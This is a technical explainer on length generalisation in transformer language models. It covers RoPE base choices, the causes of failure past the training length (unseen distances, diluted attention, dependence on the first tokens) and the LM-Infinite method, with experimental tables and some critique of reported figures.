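|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest base | 27,000 | 84,000 | 640,000 | 7.8 million | 510 million |

They then fine-tuned Llama-2 on 32,000-token texts with various bases. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy on a retrieval test dropped sharply when the base was below their bound. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval. A model with a base of 500 kept a low perplexity even at 128,000 tokens but could not retrieve a fact from a 1,000-token text, well within its original training length.

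This agrees with Chi and colleagues' finding that a short empirical receptive field keeps perplexity stable. A small base makes a model rely on nearby tokens, so adding more text hardly affects its predictions. In another experiment, Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token texts with a base of 100. The model could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens.

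Their results also show that avoiding new angles is not enough. They extended Llama-2 to 32,000 tokens in two ways, neither of which produced new angles. One used a base of 5 million, and the other used a mixture of speeds that made B negative at many distances. On a retrieval test at 30,000 tokens, the first model was right 27% of the time and the second was never right.

The bound is too strict to be a hard limit. It implies that a base of 10,000 is too small for 2,000 tokens, yet the first LLaMA, with that base, retrieved passkeys up to slightly beyond 2,048 tokens. Men and colleagues point out that several layers can pass on information from further back than one layer can. Their formula also weights all pairs of dimensions equally, while Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma relies mostly on the slowly rotating pairs.

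The best base also depends on the task. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) trained models to recognise simple patterns in strings and measured how long the strings could get before the models made mistakes. RoPE beat NoPE at six of the seven bases tested when the answer depended on the last symbol. When it depended on the first symbol, NoPE models made no mistakes up to an average length of 470, compared with 147 to 403 for RoPE, depending on the base.

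### What current open models do

Developers of open models mostly raise the base, use YaRN or do both, and then train on long texts. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists YaRN for DeepSeek-V3, which handles 128,000 tokens, a larger base for MiniMax-01, which handles 4 million, and both for Qwen-3.

Models that combine full attention with sliding windows handle positions differently in the two kinds of layer. Google's Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in the full-attention layers, then rescaled the positions there by a process like position interpolation to reach 128,000 tokens in all but the smallest model. The sliding-window layers kept a base of 10,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model trained on 8,192-token texts with a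 window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. Its developers later applied YaRN only to the full-attention layers.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares this recipe with two alternatives in a model that also trained on 8,192-token texts. Its developers extended the model to 131,072 tokens by applying YaRN only to the full-attention layers. When they trained on long texts without rescaling positions, scores on a long-context benchmark collapsed past 32,000 tokens. Raising the base in every layer also did worse than selective YaRN, and they attribute this to disturbing the window layers needlessly.

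A few developers go further and remove RoPE entirely. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested both YaRN and dropping RoPE during long-context training. Both worked well, but dropping RoPE did better on the longest texts, and the released model does not use RoPE.

The window layers need no rescaling because no distance inside a window is longer than those in training. For the same reason, rotation angles unseen in training cannot explain why Llama-2 failed when Xiao and colleagues limited it to a 1,024-token window.

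## August 2023: three causes of failure in trained language models

Rotation angles are only one of the things that change when a text outgrows the training length. In August 2023, Han and colleagues looked for the others inside large trained models. They also measured how badly four open models fail. LLaMA, Llama-2 and GPT-J use RoPE, and MPT-7B uses ALiBi. These are their perplexities on scientific papers from ArXiv:

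| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3.84 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 68,000 | 49,000 |
| Llama-2 | 3.37 | 3.76 | 8,461 | no valid number | no valid number |
| GPT-J | 3.90 | 1,285 | 1,011 | 1,617 | 278 |
| MPT-7B | 5.49 | 248 | 1,122 | 1,672 | 1,601 |

The important result is the length at which a model starts to fail, because its figures after that fluctuate and mean little. Llama-2, with a training length of 4,096 tokens, still predicts well at 4,000 but has collapsed by 8,000.

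Han and colleagues also had the models continue 100 long papers for 100 tokens and scored the overlap with the real continuation using ROUGE, a measure of shared word sequences. Llama-2 scored 31.4 after 2,000 tokens of input and 0.2 after 4,000, where the new tokens extend past its training length. Errors can compound in this test because each generated token becomes input for the next.

MosaicML's model card for MPT-7B gives a sequence length of 2,048, so the model collapsed at about twice its training length, like Llama-2. Han and colleagues give the training length as 4,000 tokens, which makes the model seem to fail earlier than it should. Their figure may come from the card's sample code, which raises the maximum length to 4,096.

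MPT-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, broke down at 4,000 tokens. This is a poor result for ALiBi, which according to the model card eliminates limits on context length. Press and colleagues had found a 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model stable up to 10,000 tokens, but the ALiBi model that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained on code also failed before reaching twice its training length. To make a version of MPT-7B for 8,000 tokens, MosaicML trained it on another 500 billion tokens at that length.

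### Distances beyond the training length

Han and colleagues argue that, on long texts, a relative encoding either stops distinguishing between long distances or produces logits that grow without limit. They state this as a theorem about the logit w(q, k, d) of a query q and a key k at distance d.

The theorem needs a measure of how many distances the encoding tells apart. Two distances count as nearly the same if swapping one for the other changes the logit by little, meaning that the squared change, averaged over the queries and keys of the training data, is at most ε. Now sort the distances from 0 to n into groups whose members are all nearly the same, and let G(n) be the number of groups. The theorem assumes that G(n) keeps growing with n. It also assumes that the family of logit functions, one for each distance, has a finite pseudo-dimension P, which measures how flexible the family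 is. The result is that

$$\max_{q,\,k,\,d \le n} |w(q,k,d)| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{4e}\left(\frac{G(n)}{2}\right)^{1/(2P)} .$$

The proof works by counting functions. If all the logits lie in a narrow range, only a limited number of functions of a given flexibility can differ noticeably from one another, so an encoding that distinguishes more and more distances must eventually use a wider range.

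The theorem makes sense only if G(n) is the smallest number of groups that satisfies its condition, which the printed version does not specify. The condition restricts only distances in the same group, so putting each distance in its own group always satisfies it. That grouping gives G(n) = n + 1 for every encoding, so the theorem would imply that logits must grow even for NoPE, whose logits don't depend on distance and need not grow.

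With that reading, the theorem applies to ALiBi but not to RoPE. ALiBi's penalty grows steadily with distance, so it separates ever more distances and its logits do become infinitely large. But they run towards minus infinity, which only removes distant tokens from attention. RoPE rotates the query and key without changing their lengths, so for given vectors

$$|s_{ij}| \le \frac{|q_i||k_j|}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

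at every distance. Its logits cannot explode unless the vectors themselves grow. RoPE escapes the theorem because it tells apart only a limited number of distances. Each of its angles repeats after a full turn, so the possible combinations of angles fit into a finite number of groups, although that number may be huge.

Even if RoPE met the assumption, the bound would be too weak to explain a collapse. Han and colleagues show that RoPE's pseudo-dimension is at most twice the number of coordinates, which is 256 for a Llama-2 head. With P = 256 and a separate group for every distance, the lower bound on the size of the largest logit rises by 0.4% between 4,096 and 32,768 tokens.

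Logits in a real model rise far more. Han and colleagues cut one long paper to 32,000 tokens and plotted the logits of the last token against all earlier ones, for one head in each layer of Llama-2. At long distances, the logits swung to much larger values than any within the training length. The plot covers one text and a few heads, but something other than the theorem has to explain the increase.

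The most likely explanation is that large terms in RoPE's sum stop cancelling. Suppose that the slowest pair of coordinates in a Llama-2 head adds 10 cos(dθ₆₄) to a logit and the next slowest subtracts 10 cos(dθ₆₃). The two pairs rotate at almost the same speed, so together they contribute at most 0.4 at any distance up to the training length of 4,096. Their sum grows to 1.2 at 8,192 and 2.6 at 16,384, and is −4.6 at 32,768. Its magnitude never exceeds 20, the limit set by the vectors' lengths. Training gave the model no reason to avoid such a combination because it was harmless within the training length.

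This mechanism explains why the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted to random points reached 8,000 outside the range of the fit. They noted that the curves stay about as small outside the range as inside it if the fit penalises large terms. They suggested that a similar penalty in training might prevent the failure but did not test this. The pairs in the example are also among the 18 slowest, whose contributions Liu and colleagues found to vary widely at long distances.

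An abnormally long query cannot by itself explain a rise in the logits confined to long distances, because it would inflate those at short distances just as much. The query may still have been too long, since the model had been malfunctioning well before position 32,000 and a malfunctioning model may produce longer vectors.

Changing the rotation speeds also corrects attention patterns. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) reports that these patterns fluctuate when a RoPE model runs on 8,000 tokens, past its training length. With rescaled positions, the patterns stayed close to the original ones and resembled those of models trained on longer texts. Position interpolation also improved LLaMA without further training. Together, these results are good evidence that unseen distances are the main cause of failure when a RoPE model first passes its training length.

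Unseen distances cannot be the only cause, because models without any positional encoding fail too. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several variants of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion more tokens. Every variant had a training length of 2,048 tokens. On books, the RoPE variant's perplexity rose from 10.2 at 2,000 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,000. The NoPE variant has no positional encoding, so its logits contain no distances, but its perplexity still rose from 11.9 to over 1,000.

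### More tokens in the softmax

The number of tokens that share the attention also grows with the text. Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its weights:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j .$$

It is zero if one token gets all the weight and ln n if n tokens share it equally. Han and colleagues proved that if every logit lies between −B and B, then

$$H \ge \ln n - 2B .$$

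The proof takes one line. The softmax denominator has n terms of at least e^(−B), and no single logit exceeds B, so for every token

$$-\ln \alpha_j = \ln\Big(\sum_m e^{s_m}\Big) - s_j \;\ge\; \ln\big(n e^{-B}\big) - B = \ln n - 2B .$$

The entropy is a weighted average of the left-hand sides, so it cannot be smaller than the right-hand side either. If the logits stay bounded, attention must spread without limit as the text gets longer. Han and colleagues measured the entropy in a LLaMA model and found that it rose steadily with length.

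Take a head in which one important token has a logit of 10 and all the others have a logit of 0. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026, and every other token adds 1 to the denominator:

| Tokens | Weight on the important token | Entropy | Equally weighted tokens with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 84% | 1.7 | 6 |
| 32,768 | 40% | 6.9 | 980 |

At 32,768 tokens, the important token still has by far the largest weight, but 60% of the head's output is now a blend of irrelevant tokens.

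The bound is much looser than this. Shifting all logits by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so logits of 0 and 10 can be treated as −5 and 5, which gives B = 5. The bound is then ln n − 10, which is negative at 4,096 tokens and only 0.4 at 32,768.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a closely related result about single weights. If δ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest logit, no token in a sequence of n tokens can get a weight of more than e^δ/n. They also showed that logits in an ordinary transformer stay within fixed limits. The input vectors come from a finite vocabulary, and each layer applies only continuous functions and weighted averages, which keep bounded vectors bounded. However sharply a head focuses in training, all its weights therefore become tiny once the input is long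 enough.

That length varies widely between heads. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Google's Gemma models on a program file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap averaged 5.8 and ranged from 0.09 to 32.7. At the average gap, no token can get more than about 8% of a head's attention weight over 4,000 tokens. A head with a gap of 32.7 could in principle keep its focus over 100 trillion tokens.

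They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the largest item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Singh and colleagues later measured the same weakening in their one-head model.

Dilution is too gradual to explain Llama-2's collapse. Between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the weight in the example falls only from 84% to 73%, while the model's perplexity rises more than 2,000-fold. YaRN's sharper attention helps at 32,768 tokens, which suggests that dilution matters more at longer lengths.

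Dilution does not explain the failure of MPT-7B either. ALiBi's shallowest head multiplies the exponentiated score of a token d places back by e^(−d/256). If all tokens matched the query equally well, an endless text would have the same total weight as about 256 tokens with no distance penalty, and tokens more than 2,048 places back would get 0.03% of the weight.

### Scaling attention by the logarithm of the length

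Because the entropy bound grows with ln n, the natural remedy is log-scaled attention, which makes the logits grow with ln n too. The first Qwen models, which Alibaba released in 2023, multiplied their logits by roughly ln n / ln L for texts longer than the training length L. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), this keeps the entropy stable as the text grows. In the example, with L = 4,096, the factor is 1.25 at 32,768 tokens. The important token's logit rises from 10 to 12.5, and its weight rises from 40% to 89%.

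Qwen's developers combined this with NTK-aware scaling of the rotation speeds and a limited attention window. They found that the lower layers were more sensitive to longer contexts than the higher ones.

A logarithm suits the problem because it turns exponentials into powers of n. If the multiplier is γ ln n, a token with a raw score a contributes

$$e^{a \gamma \ln n} = n^{\gamma a}$$

to the denominator. The lead of a high-scoring token then grows as a power of n, which can keep pace with the number of competitors.

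Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, worked out how large γ has to be in a simplified model. Every token scores 1 against itself and ρ against every other token, and there is no positional encoding. The weight a token gives itself is

$$\frac{n^{\gamma}}{n^{\gamma} + (n-1)\,n^{\gamma\rho}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1-\gamma(1-\rho)}} ,$$

so everything turns on whether γ is above or below 1/(1 − ρ). Below that value, the weights become nearly equal in a long text, each token receives the same average of the whole text, and all tokens end up pointing in the same direction. Above it, each token attends only to itself and learns nothing from the others. For ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 2. After one attention layer, the similarity between any two tokens tends to 1 below the threshold and stays at 0.5 above it. At the threshold itself it is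 0.8. The threshold stays proportional to ln n when the tokens are only roughly equally similar.

Other analyses and methods use different powers of the logarithm. YaRN's multiplier grows with the square of the logarithm. Analyses that treat the scores as random draws from a normal distribution give the square root, because the highest of n random scores tends to be further above the typical score as n grows, so the softmax needs less scaling to pick it out.

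In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) showed that these answers conflict because they assume different scores. Their method starts from the highest logit in a row and counts the tokens, N(t), whose logits lie within t of it. The critical multiplier is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t} .$$

If the multiplier grows more slowly than Λ, the top token loses its lead over the runner-up as the text lengthens. If it grows faster, one token gets all the weight. In the example with a logit of 10, every competitor scores exactly 10 below the top, so Λ = (ln n)/10. This reaches 1, the multiplier of ordinary attention, at about 22,000 tokens, where the important token's weight also falls to one half. Λ is larger if many competitors score close to the top.

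Hayase and Karakida tested this on two models and found that the best power of ln n was above 1 in one and below 1 in the other. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens with multipliers that grew as different powers of ln n. Perplexity on books and mathematical texts was lowest at a power of about 2 to 2.5, so the model's own power of 1 was too weak. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch and let it learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024. Those multipliers grew as a power of 0.4 to 0.5. The first experiment measured perplexity past the training length and the second measured multipliers learned within it, so we can't tell from them which power is right, but both results are evidence against a single law for every model.

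*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reports that at a multiplier near ln n, attention concentrates on a limited number of tokens, still selected by their content, however long the text is. These may still be the wrong tokens. Veličković and colleagues point out that in a larger set, a wrong item is more likely to have the highest logit, and sharper attention then makes the mistake worse.

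A fixed multiplier also harms performance on short texts. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the logits of their NoPE model by 1.2, its perplexity on books fell from over 1,000 to 17.1 at 4,000 tokens but rose from 11.9 to 17.0 at 2,000 tokens. The improvement at 4,000 tokens still shows that diluted attention alone can cause a collapse, since a NoPE model has no positional encoding that could fail at unfamiliar distances.

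### The unusual vectors of the first tokens

A sliding window removes both unseen distances and softmaxes over more tokens than in training. Han and colleagues tried one on their trained models, but it did not work and even degraded performance on shorter texts. They concluded that the models must depend on something else that the window removes.

Han and colleagues suspected that trained models carry hidden information about absolute position. Kazemnejad and colleagues had proved only that attention can recover a token's position without an encoding, so Han and colleagues looked for signs of this information in a trained Llama model. They ran a text of 4,096 tokens through it and projected the tokens' vectors after a given layer onto the two directions in which they varied most. Tokens from different parts of the text lay in different areas. From the second layer up, the first few tokens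 formed their own region, far from the rest.

This explains how a window can do harm by removing only old text. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values. In training, that average nearly always included the values of the first tokens, and every later layer adapted to the result. Once the window has moved past those tokens, their weight shifts to the remaining ones, and the output falls outside the range that the next layer received in training. In the earlier four-token example, deleting the first token raised the output by more than half.

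The plot shows that the first tokens have unusual vectors, which suggests but does not prove that the model needs them. Projecting the vectors onto two directions also discards most of the information. Han and colleagues also had to explain why Sun and colleagues' window had worked with XPos. They attributed it to training with the window, but Sun and colleagues imposed the window only at test time. Sun and colleagues' models were much smaller than Llama-2 and may have relied less on the first tokens.

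Dong and colleagues ran the missing test in 2024. They averaged the vectors at each layer and position over 32,000 texts. The content differs from text to text and averages out, leaving a positional vector. Subtracting this from a token's vector gives the content part. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct positional vectors, but by the seventh layer, every position did.

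They then removed parts of what the first four tokens contribute to attention and, for comparison, the same parts for tokens 4 to 256. These are the resulting perplexities on ordinary web text:

| Part removed | RoPE, tokens 1–4 | RoPE, tokens 4–256 | NoPE, tokens 1–4 | NoPE, tokens 4–256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.06 | 6.06 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| Everything (the values) | 11.98 | 6.44 | over 1,000 | 8.97 |
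| Positional vector | 12.28 | 6.24 | over 1,000 | 13.36 |
| Difference from the average positional vector | over 1,000 | 6.11 | over 1,000 | 10.23 |
| Content | 6.63 | 6.85 | 8.20 | 10.55 |

The first four tokens matter more than the next 250 because of their position; removing their content hardly changes anything. The RoPE model also depends on them, although it encodes position explicitly. Its worst result came from removing only what distinguishes the first tokens from an average position, which did far more damage than removing their values altogether. A first token that looks like any other may therefore be worse for the model than no first token.

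The positional signal also spreads from the start of the text, as Chi and colleagues' receptive fields would suggest. In a variant trained with a 512-token window and no positional encoding, the number of positions with distinct vectors grew by 512 with every layer. Its perplexity on books rose from 12.9 at 2,000 tokens to 714 at 4,000. A variant with the same window and RoPE stayed stable up to 8,192 tokens, which supports the suspicion that Chi and colleagues' windowed models failed partly because they had no encoding and depended more on the start of the text. Both variants were trained with their windows, so neither shows what happens when an engineer adds a window after training.

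Dong and colleagues' results also connect the crowded softmax to the first tokens. Past 2,048 tokens, the NoPE model's positional vectors drifted away from any it had produced in training, and the first token no longer received high attention. When they sharpened only the logits between the first tokens and the rest, perplexity at 4,000 tokens rose by 2.3 over its value at the training length, compared with 1.4 when they sharpened every logit. Most of the benefit at this length therefore came from restoring attention to the first tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the rise was 25 with only those logits sharpened and 10 with all of them sharpened.

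The same link may explain MPT-7B's failure. In ALiBi's shallowest head, the penalty on the first token is 8 at the end of a training text and 16 at twice that length, which cuts the token's attention weight before normalization by another factor of about 3,000. The first tokens are still in the text, but they get almost no attention, much as if a sliding window had moved past them. Dong and colleagues' ALiBi variant fits this explanation, since its positional vectors changed rapidly after 2,048 tokens and its perplexity rose with them. Nobody has tested the explanation on MPT-7B, and it leaves open why Press and colleagues' ALiBi models stayed stable.

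### Which causes an encoding removes and which a window removes

A relative encoding removes unseen indices, which caused absolute encodings to fail. It doesn't address the number of tokens in the softmax unless it also suppresses attention to distant tokens, as ALiBi does. It protects against unseen distances only if its formula gives sensible logits for them, which ALiBi's linear penalty does and RoPE's slowly rotating dimension pairs do not.

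A window removes unseen distances and crowding completely, as long as it is no longer than the training length. But it cuts off the first tokens, which full attention always keeps:

| Set-up on a text longer than L | Distances | Tokens in the softmax | First tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE with full attention | some unseen | more than in training | present, at unseen distances |
| ALiBi with full attention | unseen, but the penalty continues smoothly | more, but distant ones barely count | present, but faded |
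| Imposed window | all familiar | no more than in training | missing |
| Recomputed window | all familiar | no more than in training | present, because the window starts a new text |

This explains why, in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 failed with an imposed window but worked when they recomputed the window at every step.

Recent work on RoPE models usually lists only the causes of failure that arise with full attention. *Jet-Long* (2026), for example, gives two reasons why such models fail past their training length: unseen rotation angles, and attention that flattens as the number of keys grows. With full attention, the first tokens always stay in the softmax. Losing them becomes a separate problem only when a sliding window is used to solve the other two.

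## August 2023: the Λ-shaped mask and the distance ceiling

A sliding window removes distances absent from training and limits how many tokens compete in the softmax, but it also loses the first tokens. The obvious fix is to put them back, which Han and colleagues did in a method called LM-Infinite. It changes how a trained model computes attention without changing its weights. The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and won an outstanding paper award at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2024.

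### The method

The Λ-shaped mask lets each token attend to the first few tokens of the text and to a window of recent ones. In a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key, the visible cells form a strip down the left edge and a band along the diagonal, which together look like a Greek Λ. The distance ceiling then replaces any distance above the training length L with L. If S is the number of starting tokens and w is the model's own logit function, the new logit is

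$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} w\big(q_i, k_j, \min(i-j,\,L)\big) & \text{if } j \le S \text{ or } i-j < L,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Han and colleagues set the window to L, which is 4,096 for Llama-2 and 2,048 for the other models they tested, and recommend 10 to 100 starting tokens. Suppose L is 4,096, S is 10 and the model is processing token 20,000:

| Tokens | True distance | Visible | Distance used |
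|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 19,999 to 19,990 | yes | 4,096 |
| 11 to 15,904 | 19,989 to 4,096 | no | none |
| 15,905 to 20,000 | 4,095 to 0 | yes | unchanged |

The softmax covers 4,106 tokens, ten more than the longest training sequence, and the other 15,894 are masked out. In a text no longer than L, the window covers every token, so the model computes exactly what it did without the mask.

RoPE has no distance term to cap, because distance enters through the rotation of both vectors. For a RoPE model, the steps are:

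1. Rotate the query and the keys of the last L tokens by their positions, as usual, and compute their logits.
2. For starting tokens that have left the window, take the keys without any rotation and rotate the query by the angles for position L.
3. Apply one softmax to both groups of logits and average the values.

In step 2, each pair of coordinates contributes |q||k| cos(φ + Lθ), which is what RoPE gives for two tokens L places apart. At token 20,000, the ceiling limits the rotation of Llama-2's slowest pair relative to the first token to 27 degrees, the same as at the end of a training text, instead of 132 degrees.

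In ALiBi, only the penalty has to change, from m·d to m·min(d, L). In MPT-7B, where L is 2,048, the shallowest head would subtract 78 from the first token's logit at position 20,000. With the ceiling it subtracts 8, the most it subtracted in training.

The parts of the method address the three causes of failure that Han and colleagues had identified. Hiding the middle of the text keeps the number of tokens in the softmax near its training value, and the strip on the left keeps the first tokens visible. The distance ceiling is needed only for that strip, because the tokens in the window are already at distances seen in training.

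Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani had already used an encoding that stops distinguishing distances above a limit in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018), and they counted length generalisation among its benefits. But they trained their models with the limit, while Han and colleagues imposed theirs after training.

### Which parts are necessary

Han and colleagues compared four versions of LLaMA: an ordinary sliding window, the Λ-shaped mask alone, the distance ceiling alone, and the mask and ceiling together. The combination did best, and neither part was enough alone. This fits the diagnosis, since an ordinary window drops the first tokens, the mask alone keeps them but at distances that didn't occur in training, and the ceiling alone leaves thousands of middle tokens taking up weight in the softmax.

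They also varied the number of starting tokens and measured the average loss on ArXiv papers 16,000 tokens long:

| Starting tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6.43 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.81 | 4.96 |

Without starting tokens, the method is an ordinary window with a loss of 6.43, or a perplexity of about 620. Keeping one starting token lowers perplexity to 2.8. One token contains almost no information about a 16,000-token paper, so it must help through its role in the attention computation. Dong and colleagues later found that removing the content of the first four tokens hardly changed perplexity, which supports the same conclusion.

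The rise at 1,000 starting tokens and above is harder to explain, because more of the text is visible. One likely reason is that the ceiling makes all starting tokens equally distant from the query. RoPE then can't distinguish token 5 from token 900 by position, so attention depends on the content of their vectors and whatever traces of position they carry. This loss of order is harmless for ten tokens but scrambles a substantial piece of text when there are 2,000. The longer strip also adds 2,000 tokens to the softmax, and no experiment separated this effect from the loss of order.

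A third possibility depends on which tokens occur at which distances in training. In a text of 4,096 tokens, only the first ten are ever more than 4,085 places back, so a model learns how to handle only those tokens at that distance. LM-Infinite places ten starting tokens there, as in training, whereas the thousandth token was never more than 3,096 places back.

Experiments with a ceiling and no mask support this explanation. Jianlin Su, the first author of the RoPE paper, had tried this shortly before Han and colleagues' preprint, in *Rectified Rotary Position Embeddings* (2023), and called it ReRoPE. Every token stays visible, but all tokens beyond a distance w count as w places back. In Su's tests on a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 512 tokens, the model had to predict the next token in ordinary text. It was right 49.4% of the time at 512 tokens, and these were its scores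 at 4,096:

| Ceiling w | none | 64 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next tokens | 23.2% | 45.2% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 8.3% |

A ceiling at a quarter to a half of the training length almost restored the original accuracy, but one at the full training length was worse than no ceiling. A ceiling of w = 512 makes the model treat about 3,500 ordinary tokens as if they were at a distance where only the first token, or none, appeared in training. With w = 256, many different tokens had appeared at the ceiling distance during training.

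The same trick worked on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. With a ceiling of 1,024, a quarter of the training length, Su measured a loss of 1.50 at 4,000 tokens, 1.43 at 8,000 and 1.40 at 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, plain RoPE gave 8.86 and NTK-aware scaling gave 1.54. So the ceiling needs the mask when it is set at L, but a model with a lower ceiling can do without the mask, at least up to four times its training length. The crowded softmax does little harm at that range.

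The mask reduces the computation needed to apply the distance ceiling. Under ReRoPE, every key that leaves the window has to change its rotation, so software cannot simply reuse the cached keys, and Su reports much slower inference. In LM-Infinite, only the starting tokens need a second set of keys.

### Perplexity and generated text up to 32,000 tokens

Without modification, all four of Han and colleagues' models had perplexities in the hundreds or thousands soon after passing their training lengths. These are the perplexities on ArXiv papers with LM-Infinite. The last row is a version of MPT-7B that MosaicML fine-tuned on long texts, for comparison:

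| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4.38 | 4.54 | 3.68 | 4.20 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2 | 4.33 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 4.18 | 6.49 |
| GPT-J | 3.84 | 3.13 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
| MPT-7B | 5.69 | 6.76 | 5.79 | 5.98 | 4.60 |
| MPT-7B-Storywriter, without LM-Infinite | 6.46 | 5.43 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 3.61 |

The collapse is gone in every row. On web pages, too, perplexity stayed between 5 and 13 up to 16,000 tokens.

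The result for MPT-7B fits the explanation that the model failed because its first tokens lost attention weight. ALiBi already gives almost no weight to tokens more than 2,048 places back, so hiding the middle of the text should change little. The penalty on the first tokens does change, returning to its training value, and perplexity at 4,000 tokens falls from 248 to 6.76. However, Han and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately only on LLaMA.

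The individual numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern. At 2,000 tokens, Llama-2 is well within its training length, so LM-Infinite changes nothing in the computation and perplexity should be identical with and without it. The reported values are 4.33 with the method and 3.37 without, so differences of about one point in this table mean little.

LLaMA's perplexity of 1.02 at 32,000 tokens is implausible. It would mean that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 98%, on scientific prose where its perplexity was 4.20 at half that length. Few documents are this long, and one with a very repetitive ending could distort the figure. The figure may also be a loss reported by mistake as a perplexity, since a loss of 1.02 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.8, which would fit the rest of the row. Either way, it is not evidence that the model predicts better with more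 text. Past the training length, each token attends to the same number of tokens however long the document is, so most of the variation along a row must come from differences between the documents.

Han and colleagues also count their method as the best in seven of nine columns of a larger comparison. Some of the competitors, such as the XPos and Sandwich models, were much smaller and had been trained from scratch by other teams, so this result reflects the quality of LLaMA and GPT-J more than that of the mask. Comparing MPT-7B using LM-Infinite with its fine-tuned sibling is more useful. LM-Infinite was somewhat worse than the fine-tuned model from 4,000 tokens on, but it required no training.

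LM-Infinite also improved generated text. When Llama-2 continued a paper after 4,000 tokens of input, the method raised its ROUGE score from 0.2 to 30.9. With LM-Infinite, the score was 29.2 after 16,000 tokens and 20.4 after 32,000. In one example, the unmodified model continued a mathematics paper with scraps such as "of the of the", while the model with LM-Infinite wrote grammatical paragraphs in the right vocabulary. Those paragraphs make little mathematical sense, so the method restored only fluency and topic, and ROUGE can't measure more than that.

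### Two hundred million tokens

To test extreme lengths, Han and colleagues joined ArXiv papers into a text of 200 million tokens, about 49,000 times Llama-2's training length, and ran the model over it with ten starting tokens. The loss stayed flat throughout. The run took 20 hours on a single GPU, at about 2,800 tokens per second.

This shows that the model remains stable, but it can't show whether the model remembers anything. No paper depends on the ones before it, so a model that forgot each one completely would predict the next just as well. The ten starting tokens come from the opening of the first paper and have nothing to do with the later ones, which again suggests that they help because of their position.

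The 200-million-token length is also a less demanding test than it sounds. By the calculation that Chi and colleagues used for stacked windows, Llama-2's 32 layers can pass information back at most 32 × 4,095 tokens, or about 131,000. After that point, every prediction is the same function of the last 131,000 tokens and the first ten, so the remaining 199.9 million tokens repeat that computation on new text. The model's stability over those tokens rules out an error that builds up slowly, but a model that was stable over its first few hundred thousand tokens was already unlikely to fail later.

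Xiao and colleagues released StreamingLLM a month after the preprint and ran it on up to 4 million tokens. It also keeps the first tokens, but it renumbers the visible tokens consecutively instead of capping distances.

### Speed and memory

Because each token attends to at most 4,106 others, the work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Han and colleagues timed Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters on 100 papers of 32,000 tokens, using one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory:

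| | Full attention | LM-Infinite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a paper | 48.19 s | 15.26 s | 3.16 |
| Generating one token | 7.34 s | 2.70 s | 2.72 |
| Memory per paper | 33.2 GB | 4.41 GB | 7.53 |

The memory saving is close to the 7.8-fold reduction expected from the mask (32,000 / 4,106). The times are less informative because full attention did not fit on the GPU, so the experiment used software that moves parts of the computation in and out of GPU memory. Even the faster method took almost three seconds per token. The time ratios might be quite different without this overhead.

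### Bringing middle tokens back

Han and colleagues noted in their preprint that information from the hidden middle of a text can, in principle, reach the end through the layers. In their passkey test, little of it did. Accuracy still fell with length, though more slowly than in the unmodified models, which failed at once. They concluded that the mask keeps the text fluent but loses information, and they left the problem to future work.

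The published version has an optional addition for this purpose. Attention heads above a certain layer h can also attend to the k middle tokens with the highest logits, treating them as if they were L/2 places back. Each head selects its tokens separately. For Llama-2, Han and colleagues chose k = 5 and h = 5 after trying different values on a validation set of passkey prompts.

The number of tokens mattered little. Accuracy was 69% with one, 81% with three or five, and 73% with 200. The distance assigned to them mattered more:

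| Distance assigned | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys found | 78% | 79% | 81% | 68% | 63% |

As in Su's experiments, ordinary tokens work best at distances of no more than half the training length, and the ceiling of L works well only for the starting tokens.

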